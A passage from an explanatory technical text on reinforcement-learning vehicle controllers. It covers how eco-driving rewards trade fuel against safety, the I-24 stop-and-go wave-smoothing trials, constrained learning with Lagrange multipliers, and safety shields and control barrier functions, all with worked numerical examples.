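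In medium traffic, the policies that always reached the destination drove at 19.4 to 22.1 m/s. Over about 3 km, electricity cost €2.16 and wages cost €1.85 for the fastest policy, compared with €1.78 and €2.15 for the slowest. The totals were nearly equal, at €4.01 and €3.93, so the truck could slow down by 12% at no extra cost.

These results can't show whether saving energy made the truck less safe. Pathare and colleagues tested each weighting in five drives and included only policies with no collisions, because a trip cut short by a crash uses less energy. A policy that crashed in 20% of drives would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing five without a collision.

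### Approaching a traffic light

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 20 seconds. If it keeps its speed, it arrives after 13 seconds and has to stop. If it promptly slows to 10 m/s, it arrives as the light changes. Getting back to 15 m/s then takes 94 kJ instead of the 169 kJ needed from a standstill, so the car uses less fuel, and it ends up about 3 seconds ahead of where it would have been had it stopped. Slowing early also makes the ride more comfortable and gives the car more time to react.

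Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, trained controllers to drive this way and simulated them at 6,011 junctions in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The controllers cut carbon dioxide emissions at the junctions by 11–22% without reducing the number of vehicles that got through. Earlier studies, most of which covered only a few junctions, reported savings of 2% to 56%.

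The researchers judged safety by surrogate measures, which count risky situations instead of crashes, and found eco-driving as safe as conventional driving. This result is encouraging because it covers so many junctions, but the drivers' behaviour was simulated with a model. A real driver stuck behind a car doing 10 m/s towards a distant red light might overtake it.

Fuel saving conflicts with caution most clearly at an amber light. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 50 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber for 3 seconds. If it continues, it crosses the line a third of a second after the light turns red. If it responds within a second, it can stop by braking at 3.2 m/s². Stopping costs about 3.4 cents in petrol and loses time, so both the fuel reward and the progress reward favour continuing. Only a penalty for crossing on red, or a high enough chance of a collision, favours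 stopping.

Some rewards have given learned controllers little incentive to treat amber as a warning. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier reward that treated amber and green alike, and eco-driving rewards that penalised only signal violations and collisions. They added a rule for amber to their reward, which has no fuel term. Their controllers handled the critical scenarios tested, including signal changes, and kept shorter distances with less jerk than human drivers. This suggests that the amber problem is fixable, but it doesn't show what happens when a fuel penalty conflicts with the amber rule.

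In *PriEco-DRL* (2026), the controller of an electric bus starts planning for a traffic light far enough away that the bus can either arrive on green or brake comfortably. The reward includes a hard penalty for collisions, a small one for harsh braking, and another for full stops away from bus stops. The last penalty helps at a predictable light, but it applies equally when the bus has to stop for a pedestrian, so the collision penalty must be large enough to outweigh it.

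### Late braking and close following

A fuel reward can also encourage a car to wait before braking, in case the obstruction clears. Suppose a petrol car travelling at 20 m/s is 100 metres from a queue that has an even chance of moving off within 2 seconds. If the car starts slowing immediately, it needs to brake at 2 m/s². If it waits 2 seconds and the queue hasn't moved, it needs to brake at 3.3 m/s². Waiting saves about 1 cent of fuel on average.

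A car that brakes later can still stop easily on a dry road, but it would hit the queue on the slippery surface in Jiang and colleagues' test, where the tyres could provide only 2.9 m/s² of deceleration. If a crash costs €20,000, the fuel saving justifies waiting only if waiting raises the probability of a crash by less than about 1 in 2 million. Lifting off the accelerator at once would be a better compromise, because it saves fuel and starts slowing the car while the controller waits for more information.

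Following closely also saves fuel, by reducing air resistance. If it cuts the resistance on a typical car at 30 m/s by a fifth, it saves about 1.5 cents of petrol per kilometre. One additional €20,000 crash every 1.3 million km would cancel that saving.

Most of these studies use fuel formulas that give a controller no reason to tailgate. Those in Carpio and colleagues' study, the truck studies and Li and colleagues' electric car study all calculate air resistance without considering the gap to the vehicle ahead, so closing the gap saves no energy. A longer gap can even help, because it lets the controller absorb small changes in the lead vehicle's speed without braking. If designers made air resistance depend on the gap, as it does in reality, the same fuel reward would start to favour shorter gaps.

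## What happened when learned controllers were used to smooth highway traffic?

In dense traffic, a line of human drivers is often string unstable, meaning that a brief slowdown can grow from car to car until somebody stops. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic, with each car braking as it enters the wave and accelerating as it leaves. A wave can start without an accident or a lane closure.

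One car can absorb a traffic wave by holding its speed steady and letting the gap in front of it change. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 m/s and 20 seconds at 5 m/s, so it averages 10 m/s. A car that follows at a steady 10 m/s falls 100 metres further behind during each fast period and makes up the distance during the slow one. It covers the same distance in the same time without braking, and so can the cars behind it.

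Most of the fuel saving comes from the cars following the steady car, and these need no special equipment. A 1,500 kg car needs 150 kJ to accelerate from 5 back to 15 m/s, which takes about 0.018 litres of petrol at 25% efficiency. If 24 cars follow the steady car, the group can save up to about 0.4 litres per wave.

The highway trials grew out of an experiment on a 260-metre circular track, reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017). In that experiment, one automated car damped the stop-and-go waves that 21 human drivers had produced.

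### The I-24 controller and its reward

Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller for I-24 to save fuel for the cars behind as well as its own. In training, the controlled car followed a recorded drive from the motorway, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. The reward for each step was

−0.06 × fuel − 0.02 × acceleration² − 0.6 × (1 if the space gap is outside its allowed range) − 0.005 × time gap

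where fuel is the average fuel rate of all 25 cars. The last term applies only when the gap exceeds 10 metres and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s.

The controller loses 0.18 points for braking at 3 m/s² and 0.6 for a gap outside the allowed range. It loses 0.01 points for a 2-second time gap and 0.03 for a 6-second one, so the time-gap term mildly discourages long gaps. Without the gap terms, a car could minimise its fuel use and acceleration by stopping.

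If the gap exceeds 120 metres or 6 seconds, whichever is longer, a fixed rule overrides the policy and makes the car accelerate at 1.5 m/s². At 30 m/s, the controller can therefore leave a gap of up to 180 metres.

The car's sensors measure only the vehicle directly ahead, which may not slow down until the wave reaches it. To give earlier warning, a program called a speed planner smooths live traffic data for the whole motorway and sends the controller suggested speeds. The data are average speeds over stretches of about half a mile, and they arrive about three minutes late. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1.8 km in that time, so the suggestions are only a rough guide.

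Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller in simulated lines of 200 cars, eight of which used it (a penetration rate of 4%). The lead car replayed six recorded drives that the researchers had not used in training. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon across all the cars.

| Recorded drive | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.29% | 6.12% |
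| 2 | 7.04% | 9.42% |
| 3 | 9.02% | 7.23% |
| 4 | 9.23% | 8.54% |
| 5 | 17.05% | 8.37% |
| 6 (many waves) | 19.96% | 15.40% |

The paper's headline saving of over 15% comes from the sixth drive. The average across all six drives, with lane changes, was 9.2%. A 15.4% increase in miles per gallon means 13.3% less fuel for the same distance.

Removing the speed planner lowered the gain on the sixth drive from 19.96% to 16.87% without lane changes, so most of the benefit came from the car's own measurements. Raising the penetration rate to 10% increased the gain to 28.98%. The results also depend on how the researchers simulated human drivers. They chose settings that make traffic waves grow below 18 m/s, and steadier drivers would leave less for the controller to improve.

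### A failsafe instead of a crash penalty

The I-24 reward has no collision term. To prevent crashes, Lichtlé and colleagues used a failsafe, a fixed rule that overrides the learned policy when danger exceeds a threshold.

The controller needed more than a fuel reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version whose reward penalised only fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, because every step added a penalty and ending the drive early could reduce the total.

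The second version earned a point for each step and lost points for gaps outside the allowed range, but its cars still crashed. The crashes stopped in the third version, when the researchers counted the fuel used by the following cars and made the training drives longer. That policy kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for the size of the gap.

The failsafe uses an adjusted time to collision, which exaggerates the controlled car's speed:

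space gap / (speed × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − speed of the car ahead)

If this modified time to collision falls to 6 seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s². Unlike ordinary time to collision, it detects tailgating even when both cars are travelling at the same speed. For example, if both travel at 30 m/s, the formula treats the controlled car as travelling at 35 m/s, so the failsafe brakes whenever the gap is 30 metres or less.

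A 30-metre gap is too short if the car ahead makes an emergency stop. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in 56 metres, while the controlled car, braking at 3 m/s² from the same speed, needs 150 metres. The safe-gap formula therefore gives a minimum gap of almost 94 metres, even if the controlled car responds instantly. If it starts 30 metres behind, it hits the car ahead after about 3.5 seconds.

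The failsafe works better at low speed. The table assumes that both cars start at the same speed, the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the controlled car immediately brakes at 3 m/s².

| Starting speed | Failsafe gap | Gap needed | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 14 m | 10.4 m | No collision |
| 20 m/s | 22 m | 41.7 m | 10.9 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 93.8 m | 17.3 m/s |

The failsafe gap is long enough for this emergency only below about 12 m/s, so it protects the car in the slow part of a wave but not when traffic speeds up again. At 30 m/s, a 30-metre gap is enough only if the car ahead brakes no harder than 3.75 m/s².

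The policy can reduce the danger by keeping a longer gap, and in simulation it usually kept more distance than the human-driver model. But the reward does little to train it for a rare emergency stop. Once the gap is below the failsafe limit, the gap penalty is the same at 29 metres as at 1 metre. The lead car also replayed ordinary drives, which probably contained few or no emergency stops.

Lichtlé and colleagues added another safety layer when they put the controller on a real car. Jang and colleagues explain that the failsafe was meant to improve training in simulation, and that the cars had "many other failsafes" on the road. The 30-metre calculation therefore shows a weakness of the published controller, but it doesn't show how well people in the field test were protected.

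### The 100-vehicle test

The field test took place on I-24 during the morning rush hours of 14–18 November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 100-vehicle fleet of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The researchers could command acceleration directly on the Toyotas, but they could change only the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control on the other two makes.

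The learned controller in the test ran on the Nissans, where it chose the cruise control's maximum speed and one of three time gaps (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds). It was therefore not the acceleration controller that Lichtlé and colleagues had published. Jang and colleagues trained one policy for speeds below 60 mph (27 m/s) and another for higher speeds.

The only information this controller received about the car ahead was a signal that a vehicle was within about 80 metres. Without that vehicle's speed or distance, the controller could not judge how hard to brake in an emergency. The factory cruise control handled the following and braking, and a human driver was at the wheel.

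The researchers recruited 170 drivers and trained them in person. After drivers gave feedback on the ride, the researchers limited the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. The requested speed always stayed between 20 and 73 mph.

The factory system was a better safeguard than the simulated failsafe, but it could not handle every emergency either. At 30 m/s, its longest following-gap setting leaves about 60 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the follower must brake at 3.9 m/s² to avoid a collision, even if it responds instantly. That exceeds the 3.5 m/s² limit that ISO 22179 gives for adaptive cruise control at 20 m/s. If the follower takes 2 seconds to respond, which is within the range the Swedish track tests found for commercial systems, it must brake at 8 m/s². The driver or a separate emergency braking system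 would have to intervene.

One of the Toyotas instead used a controller made of explicit formulas, with no learned policy (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*). One formula calculated the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. With the braking rates from the earlier example and a 30-metre gap, that speed is about 22.7 m/s. The car would have to slow down before any emergency began, whereas the simulated failsafe would let it continue at just under 30 m/s.

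Hayat and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes that the car starts at a safe distance and that nobody makes an unsafe lane change. On the road, a close cut-in or very strong braking by the car ahead could switch the controller off. The driver had to restore a suitable gap before switching it back on. A researcher in the passenger seat monitored the system. In several cases, the front sensor lost track of the car ahead, so the software estimated the gap until the signal returned.

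On the Monday of the test week, five Nissans tested the learned controller while more than 80 others used ordinary cruise control. The controller's commands arrived late, and its speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car stopped completely. The factory system could still keep the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, which is a good reason not to let a new policy control the brakes directly.

Bad weather cancelled the main test on Tuesday. On Wednesday, more than 80 Nissans ran the learned controller, but the speed planner's server went offline for about 10 minutes and the software sometimes classified eastbound cars as westbound. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. Jang and colleagues report that 100 Nissans ran the controller on Friday, and they list no problems for that day. The number is probably rounded, since the fleet of 100 also included the other two makes.

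Jang and colleagues don't report how often drivers took over, or how many crashes and near misses occurred. Even a week without a crash would be weak evidence of safety, because the fleet drove only 22,752 miles (about 36,600 km), and the learned controller was active for only part of that distance. At the sober teenager's rate of one crash per 75,000 km, we would expect only 0.5 crashes over the full distance.

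### Did the cars smooth the traffic?

Soon after the test, the Associated Press reported that Daniel Work, one of the researchers, said the cars had eased rush-hour congestion. In a later, more cautious analysis, Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and explain that nobody can know how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars. Comparing different days doesn't solve this, because traffic varies from day to day.

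Researchers tracked traffic with roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of I-24 and estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration. They then compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles farther back. The closer vehicles used less fuel on average, and their speeds varied less.

On Friday, the researchers also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic. It was 10.23 within 300 metres behind a controlled car, 29% lower than the 14.40 measured between 300 and 600 metres behind. This is consistent with the controlled cars absorbing traffic waves.

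The fuel comparison is weaker because it measures fuel per second instead of per kilometre, and vehicles closer to a controlled car were also driving more slowly. The researchers assigned the controlled cars to particular lanes, so these cars may also have been in different traffic from the vehicles farther away.

Published figures for the energy saving need careful reading. The 9% in Jang and colleagues' conclusion comes from simulation. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, by Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), lists a field result of 12–16% for the learned controller and cites the 2025 journal version of Jang and colleagues' paper. The 2024 version gives no percentage saving for the road test.

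The Toyota data show more directly how a car absorbs a wave, although the car's controller was not learned. Hayat and colleagues measured a speed variance of 19.6 m²/s² in traffic up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s² in traffic up to 400 metres behind it, a reduction of 52%. The standard deviation of speed fell from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s.

Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the Toyota, and when the researchers included all traffic up to 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5% higher than ahead of it. One controlled car can therefore smooth a short stretch of traffic, but smoothing a whole motorway would take many. The comparison also covers only one wave on one morning, which isn't enough to estimate an average benefit.

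### How large does the gap need to be?

In March 2026, Ji and colleagues estimated how far wave smoothing could cut carbon dioxide emissions on I-24 if cars limited the extra room they left. They used camera data from 40 weekday mornings in 2024 to reconstruct more than 500,000 drives. For each drive, they calculated a smoother one with the same start, finish and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a set distance behind it.

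A car can get much of the carbon dioxide saving without opening a very large gap. When the gap was limited to 0.1 miles (161 metres), average savings for passenger cars ranged from 9.80% to 14.08% across the four lanes. A limit of 0.02 miles (32 metres) still reduced emissions by 6% to 11%. In one example, doubling the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 miles raised the saving only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

These figures estimate what is possible and do not measure what a controller achieved. The calculation uses the whole recorded drive, so it can adjust the car's speed for every wave in advance. It also assumes that nobody moves into the gap. However, it counts only one smoothed vehicle at a time, and Ji and colleagues expect larger savings when several cooperate.

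Their findings also qualify the I-24 simulation result that the drive with many waves gave the largest savings. On the real motorway, the potential savings were smallest, at about 2.5%, on a day when an accident had closed several lanes and the waves were especially severe. Smoothing long, deep slowdowns requires a larger gap than the limit allows. The best days had lighter waves and savings of about 17%, so it helps to act before a wave becomes severe.

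Heavy trucks could save more fuel than cars, about 26% to 32% with the 0.1-mile limit. They are also a natural choice because their long stopping distances already require extra room, so the same gap can save fuel and reduce the risk of a crash.

### Cut-ins and tailgating

Ji and colleagues warn that large gaps encourage other drivers to cut in and impatient drivers to tailgate. At 10 m/s, a gap of 161 metres has room for eight cars with normal time gaps of 1.5 seconds. They report that both behaviours occurred in earlier field experiments, citing Nice, Gunter and colleagues (2024), *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*. That work looks for a compromise between the speed of the surrounding traffic and the slower speeds that would damp the waves. INFORMS (2023), a society for operations research, also described the risk of slow driving and large gaps angering other motorists.

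A cut-in takes away some of the room the controller needs to absorb the wave, and it can start a new disturbance. If the controlled car is travelling at 20 m/s and another car moves in 20 metres ahead at 17 m/s, the adjusted time to collision is 3 seconds. The simulated failsafe therefore brakes at 3 m/s² for about one second, and the cars behind have to slow down too.

The simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues included cut-ins, with a probability that depended on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. On the fifth recorded drive, lane changes reduced the improvement in miles per gallon from 17.05% to 8.37%. But the simulator adjusted the position of each new car to keep it at a safe distance, so the test could not measure how many crashes cut-ins cause.

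When a driver tailgates the controlled car, the danger depends on how hard that car brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the driver behind takes one second to react. If the controlled car brakes at 3 m/s², the driver can brake at 6 m/s² and stay at least 7 metres away. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver will hit it at a closing speed of 8 m/s even if they also brake at 8 m/s².

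The failsafe brakes too weakly for an emergency ahead, but the weak braking also protects a tailgater. The controller has no information about the car behind, so it can't take the tailgater into account when choosing its speed or gap.

### The loss of throughput

Large gaps can also reduce throughput. Suppose 25 cars, each 5 metres long, travel at 10 m/s with time gaps of 1.5 seconds. Each takes up 20 metres, so the group occupies 500 metres. If one controlled car keeps an extra 26 metres in front of it, the group takes up 526 metres and the lane carries about 5% fewer vehicles an hour.

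Lichtlé and colleagues found a throughput loss of the same size on the sixth recorded drive, at a 4% penetration rate with lane changes. Allowing larger gaps generally saved more fuel but reduced throughput further. Lane changes helped throughput because human drivers moved into some of the gaps.

A 5% loss of capacity may not matter on a road with room to spare, but it creates a queue on a full one. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour arrive in a lane that can carry only 1,900. After an hour, 100 vehicles are waiting, and the average delay for those that arrived during the hour is about 1.6 minutes. If drivers' time is worth €15 an hour, that delay costs an average of about 40 cents per driver. If a car normally uses 0.8 litres of petrol over 10 km, a 13.3% fuel saving is worth only 18 cents at €1.70 a litre.

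Smoothing doesn't always reduce throughput. Jang and colleagues simulated the controller from the field test with 4% of vehicles using it, and tried two versions of the speed planner. In traffic with a large wave, the controller cut fuel use per mile by 17% to 23% and raised throughput by about 2% to 3%, while average speed fell by about 2%. In a simulated bottleneck, throughput rose by almost 15%. One possible reason is that stop-and-go driving wastes road space, because cars leave uneven gaps as they accelerate out of a jam.

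In the same work, the low-speed policy saved fuel but was too slow for free-flowing traffic, where it reduced average speed by 28% to 34%. The researchers avoided this by switching to the high-speed policy above 60 mph. That policy kept traffic at its normal speed but saved almost no fuel.

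## Can safety be enforced instead of traded off?

With a penalty for crashes, a policy that crashes can still score best if it gains enough reward elsewhere. A constraint rules out any policy that exceeds a set limit, however much reward it earns. In an exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy has a return of 90 and a safety cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a safety cost of 5. If the limit on safety cost is 8, only the second is acceptable. With a penalty of 2 points per unit of safety cost, the first scores higher, by 66 points to 60, and the penalty has to exceed about 2.9 before the second does.

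Engineers can limit the average number of crashes while the policy trains, or they can check every action before the car carries it out.

### Limiting the average crash rate

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the usual form of the first approach:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected return, J_c is its expected total cost and d is the limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, and there is no discounting, J_c is the share of drives that end in a crash. A limit of 0.001 then allows one crash per 1,000 drives.

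Most methods solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a crash penalty that the training program adjusts. They repeat three steps.

1. Run the current policy and measure its return and its crash share.
2. Adjust the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, as in ordinary training with a crash penalty of λ.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The number η sets how fast λ changes.

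Suppose d is 0.001, η is 1,000 and λ starts at 0. If 5% of the first drives end in a crash, λ rises to 49. If the adjusted policy crashes in 2% of drives, λ rises by another 19, to 68. Once fewer than 0.1% of drives end in a crash, λ starts to fall, and the policy can take slightly more risk to make more progress.

The multiplier also changes which actions training encourages. In another exercise from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.8, so it leads to more cost than expected. With λ at 2, the combined advantage is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4 and the action becomes more likely, but with λ at 4 it would be −0.2 and the action would become less likely.

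With this method, a designer chooses an acceptable crash rate instead of guessing a penalty. The method can also handle several limits at once. For example, *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses one multiplier for a racing car's turning rate and another for its sideways slip.

However, the limit applies to an average. Suppose a cyclist appears in one drive out of 1,000. A policy that hits every cyclist and otherwise drives perfectly meets the limit of one crash per 1,000 drives. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a limit applied to a whole drive doesn't guarantee safety at each moment.

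Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this. The crash share can't be below zero, so λ could never fall, and it would keep rising as long as any training drives ended in a crash. Eventually the best policy might be to stay parked. It's also hard to measure whether a policy meets a small limit. A policy that crashes on average once per 1,000 drives has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a crash, and the program would then lower λ.

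*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a refinement called Feasible Actor Critic, in which the multiplier depends on the situation, so it could be large near a cyclist and zero on an empty road. This addresses the averaging problem in principle, but the program has to learn the multiplier from training drives, so it is least reliable in situations that were rare in training. Violations also have to occur before the program can correct them, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

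### Checking every action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) distinguishes three ways to prevent a network's unsafe choices from being carried out. Masking removes unsafe actions from the options before the network chooses. Replacement substitutes a safe action if the network chooses an unsafe one; the I-24 failsafe was a simple example. Projection changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action. Researchers often call software that does any of these a shield.

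Suppose a network chooses to accelerate at 1 m/s², but only braking at 2 m/s² or harder is safe. Masking would have removed acceleration from the available actions before the network chose. Replacement might brake at the full 6 m/s², while projection would brake at 2 m/s².

Masking suits a network that picks from a list of manoeuvres. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no masking methods for continuous actions such as an exact steering angle. In one of the survey's two comparisons with projection, masking reached the goal less often, but in the other it learned slightly faster.

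To decide which actions are safe, all three methods must predict what other road users will do. The simplest prediction is that they keep their current speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes this and predicting only the most likely action as ways to make the safety check fast enough. Set-based prediction instead calculates every position another vehicle could reach.

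For example, suppose a car is approaching a junction at 15 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². The table shows where its front bumper could be, measured from its current position.

| Time from now | At constant speed | All reachable positions | Length of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 11–16.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 14–36 m | 22 m |
| 3 s | 45 m | 14–58.5 m | 44 m |

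A manoeuvre is safe if the controlled car stays out of the whole range at every moment. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that used this test to mask unsafe lane changes and switched to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remained. In tests on recorded motorway traffic, the system avoided all collisions and learned substantially faster than a policy that explored without a mask.

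A shield's definition of safety can be much weaker than a set-based one. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated motorway shield that allows no risk under its own model of traffic, which in practice means keeping a distance of 20 metres. With the braking rates from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example (8 m/s² for the car ahead, 6 m/s² for the follower and a half-second response), 20 metres is enough only at speeds below about 21 m/s.

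### A check that looked one second ahead

Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a replacement check at Ford. Their network picked one of 12 manoeuvres every second on a simulated three-lane motorway. The check required

distance − 3 seconds × closing speed > 15 metres

and, if that failed while the car was closing on the one ahead, it chose the acceleration from a fixed rule based on time to collision. The car braked hard at 2 seconds or less, braked normally between 2 and 3, and held its speed above 3. The check also blocked lane changes off the edge of the road or into gaps that were too small.

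When the network was trained with the check, its policy settled after about 2,000 simulated drives. It never learned a usable policy without the check, and its drives always ended in a collision.

But the published thresholds don't guarantee safety. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of just over 15 metres, the closing speed is zero and the check passes. If the car ahead then brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the simulation, the check fails one second later. The time to collision is still about 3.3 seconds, so the fixed rule holds the following car's speed, even if the network selected braking. After another second, the rule makes the car brake hard, but too late to avoid a collision at a closing speed of about 8 m/s. The reward discouraged such short time gaps, but the check did not rule them out.

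### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula for the safety margin, h, which is zero or positive whenever the car is safe. At each step, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. If h is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the next value must be at least 0.4. As long as the car can satisfy the condition at every step, h may shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

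The condition can require harder braking than the car is capable of. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 20 m/s, h is the gap, α is 0.2 and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. The car covers 2 metres per step, so the condition lets it keep its speed until the gap is down to 10 metres. It then has to slow from 20 to 16 m/s within one step, which is a deceleration of 40 m/s². If its brakes can manage only 6 m/s², it hits the queue at almost 17 m/s.

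A smaller α makes the car brake sooner but also makes it crawl as it nears the queue. With α at 0.02, braking starts 100 metres from the queue, at a comfortable 4 m/s². At ten metres, the car is limited to 2 m/s, although it could stop safely from nearly 11 m/s.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) solves this by looking further ahead. For each possible action, its filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle then braked to a standstill along its route. The smallest margin during this braking becomes the barrier. In the queue example, this margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, or gap − speed² / 12.

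At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the queue, the margin is 6.7 metres. Holding speed for one step reduces it to 4.7 metres, and a second step reduces it to 2.7. With α at 0.5, the filter allows both steps. A third would leave 0.7 metres, less than half of 2.7, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2 m/s². Full braking would leave the margin unchanged, so the car always has at least one action that satisfies the condition. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and the simpler filter lacks it.

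When two cars approach each other, both can use up the same margin at once. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the margin between them, giving a larger share to the car that is heading towards the other. Each car can then choose its action without waiting for the other's choice.

### The roundabout and junction tests

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on maps of a roundabout and a junction without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany. Up to 16 simulated cars drove at once, all using the same policy and filter. To make the test hard, the researchers used ten policies from early in training, when they still drove fast and crashed often. Each filter ran for 60 simulated minutes.

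The last column shows how many times the software failed to adjust an action and switched a car to full braking, its backup plan.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Same margins, but looking only one step ahead | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
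| Replacement with full braking | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Looking ahead to a standstill | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

All of the one-step filters had collisions, and every collision followed a step at which no available action satisfied the condition. The filters that looked ahead to a full stop had no collisions. Safety and progress improved together, mainly because a car that crashed never reached its exit. A filter can therefore improve a bad policy without slowing traffic, but it may still have drawbacks when the policy already drives well.

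Two other filters avoided collisions but lost their guarantee in some runs, which a collision count alone would not show. One used a fixed prediction time and divided the margin equally between cars. In 14 of 60 runs, it reached states from which its own backup plan would have broken the safety limits.

In another test, filtered policies replaced the human drivers of 1,264 vehicles recorded at the roundabout, covering 115 km. There were no collisions, and the median trip time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Most of the saving came at the entry, where 2.0% of the policy-driven cars stopped, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers.

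That speed depended on ignoring the right of way. Human drivers entered half the time when the approaching car was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies did so when it was only 1.4 seconds away. In one example, a car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. Jerk was also about four times as high as with human drivers, because neither the reward nor the filter limited it. The filter enforced only the constraints in its formula, so the policy could still sacrifice comfort and courtesy to save time.

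### What each guarantee assumes

The proof by Xu and colleagues applies to the vehicle model in their simulator, and they haven't yet tested the filter on real vehicles. Every car also has to broadcast its exact position, speed and route by radio, without delay. The table compares these conditions with those for the other methods.

| Method | Sensing | Vehicle | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
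| Limit on average crashes | As in training | As in training | Behave as in training |
| Masking with one predicted path | Detects everyone who matters | Completes the chosen manoeuvre | Follow the predicted path |
| Masking with set-based prediction | Detects everyone who matters | Completes the manoeuvre or the fallback | Stay within assumed limits on their motion |
| Barrier filter that looks ahead to a standstill | Exact and without delay | Moves and brakes as modelled | Run the same filter |

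Small errors in the vehicle model can make a shield unsafe. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) requires a shield's parameters, including the mass, to match the real system. Suppose a shield assumes that a 1,500 kg vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². With another 500 kg on board and the same braking force, the vehicle brakes at only 4.5 m/s². Its stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 33 to 44 metres, so the shield lets it drive 11 metres too close. On the slippery road in Jiang and colleagues' test, the shortfall would be 36 metres.

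The barrier guarantee also requires that a crash is still avoidable when the filter starts, and whenever another road user appears. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can break that condition. If the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it was travelling at less than 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Designers could make the filter assume that every parked van hides a pedestrian, but then the car would slow down for every van. They therefore still trade safety against progress when they choose which dangers the filter assumes.

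Delayed information has a similar effect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a CARLA junction that accounts for anything the other car might have done since the last observation. As the delay increased in half-second steps, the shield intervened earlier and for longer.

### Relying on the override

A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to drive safely. Suppose the shield requires braking at 2 m/s². Whether the policy proposes holding speed, accelerating gently or accelerating hard, projection replaces the proposal with the same braking. The car ends up in the same place with the same reward, so training does not favor the less dangerous proposal.

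If the policy chooses to accelerate towards a queue and the shield brakes instead, but the training program records the acceleration with the safe outcome, the critic will also rate acceleration too highly. It needs to learn from the action the car carried out.

One remedy is to penalise the policy for needing correction. Nageshrao and colleagues recorded each rejected action as if it had caused a collision. Xu and colleagues subtracted points in proportion to the size of the correction. With their settings, the penalty for changing a proposed acceleration by 5 m/s² for one step was about 0.11 points.

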